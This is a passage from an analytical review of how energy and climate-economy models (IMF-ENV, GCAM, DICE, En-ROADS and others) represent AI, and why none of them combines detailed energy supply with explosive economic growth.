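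The function g_E describes how much capacity developers can add, which depends on capability, capital and policies u such as a cap on power, and s_E describes the loss of existing capacity. In the second equation, c is the rate of reinvestment, δ is now the share of capital that wears out, and χ(I) is the cost of deploying AI.

The exponent ζ determines whether the flow of money can drive runaway growth. If ζ is 1 and deployment costs nothing, capital grows at a steady rate of c − δ. If ζ is below 1, capital eventually levels off. If ζ is above 1, growth accelerates once capital exceeds a critical level. With c = 0.15, δ = 0.05 and K starting at 1, capital becomes infinite after about 81 years if ζ is 1.1, and after about 41 years if ζ is 1.2.

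By this standard, the self-reproducing economies above have a ζ of exactly 1, because doubling everything doubles output.

Jafari and colleagues also treat power as a means of control. They derive a ceiling on how fast AI can improve from a data centre's power supply, cooling and data connections, and show when that ceiling rules out a singularity. In their equations, though, developers buy energy with capital, and building new capacity takes no energy. A power shortage can therefore slow AI without slowing the construction of power stations, so the model has no energy payback time to limit how quickly developers can escape the shortage.

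## Energy and climate models to which AI has been added

Economists who study energy and climate policy already have models that include power stations, fuel prices and grids, and several groups have recently added AI to them. These models could in principle supply the energy detail that most growth models lack, but so far none of their economies grows much faster than 4% a year.

### Electricity prices in the IMF's model

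*Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) uses the International Monetary Fund's IMF-ENV model. The model divides the world into 25 regions and each region's economy into 36 sectors, and solves for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market at once. Each sector combines its inputs through constant elasticity of substitution (CES) functions. Electricity comes from eight technologies, including coal, gas, nuclear, solar and wind, and any increase in generation requires a larger grid.

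Bogmans and colleagues model AI as higher productivity in the IT sector. They raise productivity until the sector's electricity demand matches forecasts for data centres, so the speed of AI's expansion is an assumption of the model rather than a result. In the United States, data centres' electricity use is forecast to rise from 178 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 to 606 TWh in 2030.

In the annex to the IMF's *Power Hungry* (2025), world GDP grows by an extra 0.5 percentage points a year between 2025 and 2030. About 65% of this gain comes from the IT sector and the rest from other sectors.

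| Region | Growth of data centres' power demand | Rise in electricity price by 2030 | Rise if renewables and the grid can't expand quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% a year | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Europe | 13% a year | 0.45% | 3.6% |
| China | 10% a year | 0.35% | 5.3% |

The last column combines two limits. Solar and wind power can grow no faster than they did on average over the previous five years, and investment in the grid stays at the level it would have had without AI. The grid limit matters more. (The 0.9% is slightly uncertain, because the paper's introduction assigns it to a scenario with renewable subsidies and its results section to current policies.)

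Even the 8.6% price increase would hardly slow any business through costs alone. Costs would rise by 0.4% for a bakery that spends 5% of its budget on energy, and by just over 1% for a data centre company, for which electricity is 13% to 15% of costs. The larger effect comes from moving electricity between users. If the American grid doesn't expand further, data centres take power from energy-intensive manufacturing, whose growth falls by 0.3 percentage points a year, and GDP growth falls by 0.1 percentage points. A shortage of energy therefore reduces output in IMF-ENV, unlike in most models of explosive growth.

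The test is mild, however. Without the two limits, AI adds 8% to the American electricity supply over six years, or about 1.3% a year on top of other growth. By comparison, an economy that grew by 30% a year without using energy more efficiently would need 30% more energy every year.

### Demand for computing in GCAM

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) looks further ahead, to 2050, but covers only the United States. It uses the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which links energy markets, land use and emissions. GCAM calculates energy prices but takes population and economic growth as inputs, so neither AI nor expensive electricity can change how fast the economy grows in the model.

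Kim and colleagues add a sector that sells computing and buys electricity:

electricity use = operations × electricity per operation

Demand for operations depends on income and price. In the baseline, it rises by 2.5% for each 1% increase in income and falls by 0.7% for each 1% increase in price. Electricity use per operation stays constant. Kim and colleagues set it at twice the value in the literature to match actual electricity use. AI data centres then use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of American electricity.

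Changing the price elasticity to −0.2 or −1.2 moves electricity demand by no more than 5%. Changing the income elasticity has a much larger effect. A value of 1.6 lowers demand by 56%, and a value of 3.5 raises it by 146%, according to a chart in the review version of *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026). Kim and colleagues conclude that policies that work only through prices would have limited effect.

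I don't think the experiment supports quite that much.

A price elasticity affects demand only when the price changes. A response of 5% suggests that the price of computing changes by only about 10% in these scenarios. If a shortage doubled the price, demand would fall by 38% with an elasticity of −0.7 and by 56% with an elasticity of −1.2.

The income results show that the model is far from explosive growth. Both percentages are consistent with income rising about 2.5-fold over the whole period, which an economy growing by 30% a year would achieve in three and a half years. With an income elasticity of 2.5, demand for computing in that economy would grow by 93% a year. At constant efficiency, data centres would go from using 4% of American electricity to using as much as the country's entire present supply in about five years. Even an elasticity of 1.6, the bottom of the range that Kim and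 colleagues take from studies of comparable services, would mean growth of 52% a year.

They also try two paths for efficiency. If computing per unit of electricity doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 (about 34% a year), electricity demand falls to levels they consider implausibly low. A slower path, of about 11% a year, reduces demand less. The fast path isn't far from the recent trend in AI chips, so the model probably underestimates demand for computing. Data centres' electricity use has grown by 12% a year while chips became about 30% more efficient each year, which suggests that computing grew by about 45% a year. Rising incomes can't explain that growth. People buy more computing mainly because AI has become more useful, and GCAM has no variable for this.

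### AI in the DICE climate model

In the DICE model, developed by William Nordhaus, a growth model and a simple climate model are joined together. Economists call this an integrated assessment model, a label that Epoch AI also uses for *GATE*. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add a sector in which capital and labour produce AI services. Output in the rest of the economy is

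Y = A K^γ L^(1−γ)

and AI raises it in two ways. As machines take over tasks, capital's exponent γ rises. AI also speeds up productivity growth:

(growth rate of A) = (growth without extra AI) + θ × (extra AI services) × A^(−φ)

The constant θ sets the strength of the effect, and φ again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A planner chooses how much to invest in AI and in everything else.

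Ye and colleagues compare a case in which AI resembles earlier information technology with one in which it resembles a new industrial revolution. The table shows the results under weak climate policy.

| Case | Growth of GDP per person in 2100 | Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | Extra warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional AI | 1.8% a year | 61.8 | – |
| Like information technology | 2.1% a year | 76.2 | 0.1°C |
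| Like an industrial revolution | 4.1% a year | 111.1 | 0.8°C |

Ye and colleagues call growth in the last case explosive, but at 4.1% a year income takes 17 years to double. They chose the parameters to reproduce the growth of past industrial revolutions, so the 4.1% is not a forecast. The equations would allow much faster growth. If γ reached one, output would be Y = A K, as in the fully automated economies described earlier.

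Energy isn't a separate sector. Emissions depend on the amount of capital instead:

emissions = (share that AI doesn't save) × (carbon per unit of ordinary capital × K + carbon per unit of AI capital × K_AI)

K_AI is the capital in the AI sector. This sector emits more per dollar because data centres use a lot of energy. Climate policy can remove some of these emissions at a cost.

This shortcut works well for some purposes. It includes the emissions from making chips and building data centres, which counting only electricity use would leave out. It also separates the emissions of computing from those of a larger economy. In the industrial-revolution case, computing adds 40.4 billion tonnes a year by 2100 and growth in the wider economy adds 21.2 billion. AI would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 90% to offset its own effect on emissions. Because the model includes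 the economic damage from warming, it can also show that climate policy makes AI a better investment. With warming limited to 2°C, the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 is 12.7%, compared with 5.1% under weak policy.

But the model can't represent an electricity shortage. A data centre without electricity adds as much to output, and emits as much carbon, as one that is running. The model also can't distinguish machines that use half as much electricity from machines whose electricity produces half as much carbon per unit. The climate benefit is the same, but cleaner electricity requires building power stations. In the model, the cost of cutting emissions depends on the fraction cut, so an economy whose energy needs quadruple in five years pays the same share of its output for clean energy as one whose needs stay constant.

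### Energy use outside data centres

Harding and Moreno-Cruz (2024), in *Watts and Bots*, estimate how much more energy the rest of the American economy will use because AI makes it more productive. They start with ratings of how far AI could help with each of 19,265 tasks, and average the ratings for each occupation and then for each of 55 industries. They assume that firms can profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to AI and save 27% of the labour costs of the tasks they automate. Each industry's output rises accordingly, and its energy use rises in the same proportion.

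The total is 28 petajoules (7.8 TWh) a year, about 0.03% of American energy use. Bogmans and colleagues assume that data centres' electricity use will rise by about 55 times that amount from 2024 to 2030. Georgia Tech (2025) describes the 0.03% as an annual increase, but the calculation compares an economy that has adopted AI with one that hasn't, so the figure is more naturally read as a one-time increase.

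Education accounts for nearly half of the total. In the data, it uses over a thousand times as much energy per dollar of output as publishing, which looks more like a problem with the data than a real difference. The broader conclusion doesn't depend on this figure. Even if firms could automate every exposed task and save all the labour costs, the method would estimate an increase in energy use of only a few percent.

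That is because the method leaves out nearly everything that produces explosive growth. Higher output doesn't lead to investment in more machines, AI doesn't speed up research, and no industry grows at the expense of another. The method also doesn't model energy supply, so supply can't limit energy use as output rises. Harding and Moreno-Cruz, whose work Google funded, acknowledge that they probably underestimate AI's effect on productivity and that they ignore energy savings from AI, which would have the opposite effect on their energy estimate.

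*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (2026) combines estimates of AI's effect on occupations with surveys of energy use in American buildings, industry and freight. It includes both efficiency gains and the rebound effect, which is the extra energy people use because efficiency has made something cheaper.

### An optional growth effect in En-ROADS

Of the models in this section, En-ROADS comes closest to combining energy supply with growth from AI. It simulates the world's energy and climate, and its developers added data centres and AI in July 2026, according to Climate Interactive's *New in En-ROADS* (2026). To calculate data centres' electricity use, the model multiplies population, GDP per person, computing per dollar of GDP and electricity per unit of computing. Data centres draw on the general grid, where energy sources compete.

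Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence in En-ROADS* explains that more use of AI makes it cheaper and more useful, which leads to more use. In a second feedback loop, AI raises productivity, which enlarges the economy, and a larger economy buys more computing. Since the cost of computing includes energy, expensive electricity could slow both loops.

The loop through the whole economy is off by default because, according to Climate Interactive's *Data Centers and Artificial Intelligence (AI) FAQs*, estimates of the productivity gain differ too much. Users who switch it on have to choose a maximum gain, so AI raises the level of output but can't keep accelerating its growth.

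In *Can AI's climate benefits outweigh its costs?*, Walsh gives the example of a 25% gain in gross world product, which raises warming in 2100 from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. The direct effect of data centres is only about a tenth of a degree. An economy growing by 30% a year would grow by 25% in about ten months.

Without the productivity gain, data centres' electricity use rises 2.8% a year, from 810 TWh in 2026 to nearly 6,500 TWh in 2100. Their emissions reach 1.25 billion tonnes of CO₂, compared with the 40.4 billion that Ye and colleagues attribute to computing in their industrial-revolution case. If all of those 40.4 billion tonnes came from electricity as carbon-intensive as today's, data centres would use about two and a half times as much electricity as the whole world does now. Actual electricity use would be lower because some of the emissions come from manufacturing. The DICE model cannot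 be used to check whether anyone could build that many power stations.

### Why detailed energy supply and explosive growth rarely meet

The next table compares these models with two growth models from earlier sections.

| Model | Energy supply | Role of AI | Effect of AI on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF-ENV (Bogmans and colleagues) | Eight technologies and a grid | Raises productivity in the IT sector | Adds 0.5 points a year to 2030 |
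| GCAM (Kim and colleagues) | Energy markets | Buys electricity | None |
| DICE with AI (Ye and colleagues) | None, only carbon per unit of capital | Raises productivity and capital's exponent | Raises growth per person to as much as 4.1% a year |
| *Watts and Bots* (Harding and Moreno-Cruz) | None, only energy per dollar of output | Raises productivity by industry | A single small gain |
| En-ROADS (Climate Interactive) | Competing energy sources | Buys electricity and can raise productivity | None by default, a limited gain if switched on |
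| *GATE* | A fixed factor and a ceiling on computing | Replaces workers | Can exceed 30% a year |
| Lemoine | The economy builds it | None explicitly, but robots make panels and robots | Energy can grow explosively, output much more slowly |

Two pieces of work partly bridge the gap between models of explosive growth and detailed energy models. Lemoine's model has both self-reproducing machines and endogenous energy supply, and the input-output calculations in *The AI Industrial Explosion* series combine explosive growth with a solar power sector. Neither includes the fuel markets, grids and competing technologies found in IMF-ENV or GCAM.

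Other recent work mostly models either energy or explosive growth, but not both. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) combines nine climate policies with four paths for data centres, taken from International Energy Agency scenarios. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, plot an explosive path for GDP and argue that the environmental damage could be catastrophic, because growth would overwhelm any gains in efficiency. They may be right, but they don't model the energy supply this path would need. A project at CEMRACS, a 2026 research programme, aims to build a climate-economy model in which AI displaces workers and may raise or lower energy demand.

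Energy models usually take economic growth as given, which is part of the difficulty. For the IMF-ENV baseline, Bogmans and colleagues adjust labour productivity until GDP matches the IMF's forecasts, and they take the labour supply from population projections. To produce explosive growth, they would have to let AI add workers throughout the economy and let the resulting output pay for more AI and power stations.

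The cost of expanding energy supply is harder to assess because the evidence comes from slow growth. In IMF-ENV, 8% more American electricity raises its price by 0.9%. If that relationship held for larger increases, each doubling of supply would raise the cost of a unit of energy by about 8%. With limits on renewables and the grid, the price rises by 8.6%, and each doubling would more than double the cost, even if supply still grew by the full 8%. In the earlier model of rising energy costs, hyperbolic growth was possible only if the cost increase per doubling stayed below 39%. Results from IMF-ENV could therefore imply that hyperbolic growth is possible or that it is not, depending on how quickly people can expand solar power, wind power and the grid. However, neither estimate is a good guide to several doublings, and the limits in the IMF study describe only the years to 2030.

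Users of En-ROADS can also assume that computing becomes more efficient through learning, for example that each doubling of computing capacity lowers the energy used per unit of computing by 20%. If capacity grows by 3% a year, energy per unit falls by less than 1% a year. If capacity grows by 30% a year, energy per unit falls by about 8%, and total electricity use for computing rises by only 19% a year. But as with energy efficiency in general, these gains may depend more on time than on growth.

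There are also computational obstacles. DICE and GCAM normally use five-year steps, and an economy growing by 30% a year becomes 3.7 times as large in that time, so a shortage could begin and end within one step. Smaller steps would fix this, but hyperbolic growth causes a separate problem. Ye and colleagues can be confident that their solution is the best one because their problem is concave, which roughly means that extra investment always brings diminishing returns. Hyperbolic growth usually requires increasing returns. With increasing returns, a program searching for the best investment plan can return one that is better only than similar plans.

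Researchers could avoid some of this work by linking two existing models. A growth model would calculate energy demand, an energy model would return the price and the amount available, and the two would repeat the exchange until their results matched. The energy model would still need a believable limit on how many power stations, solar panels and power lines an economy full of robots could build in a year, and researchers can't estimate that limit from data on an economy that grows by 3% a year.
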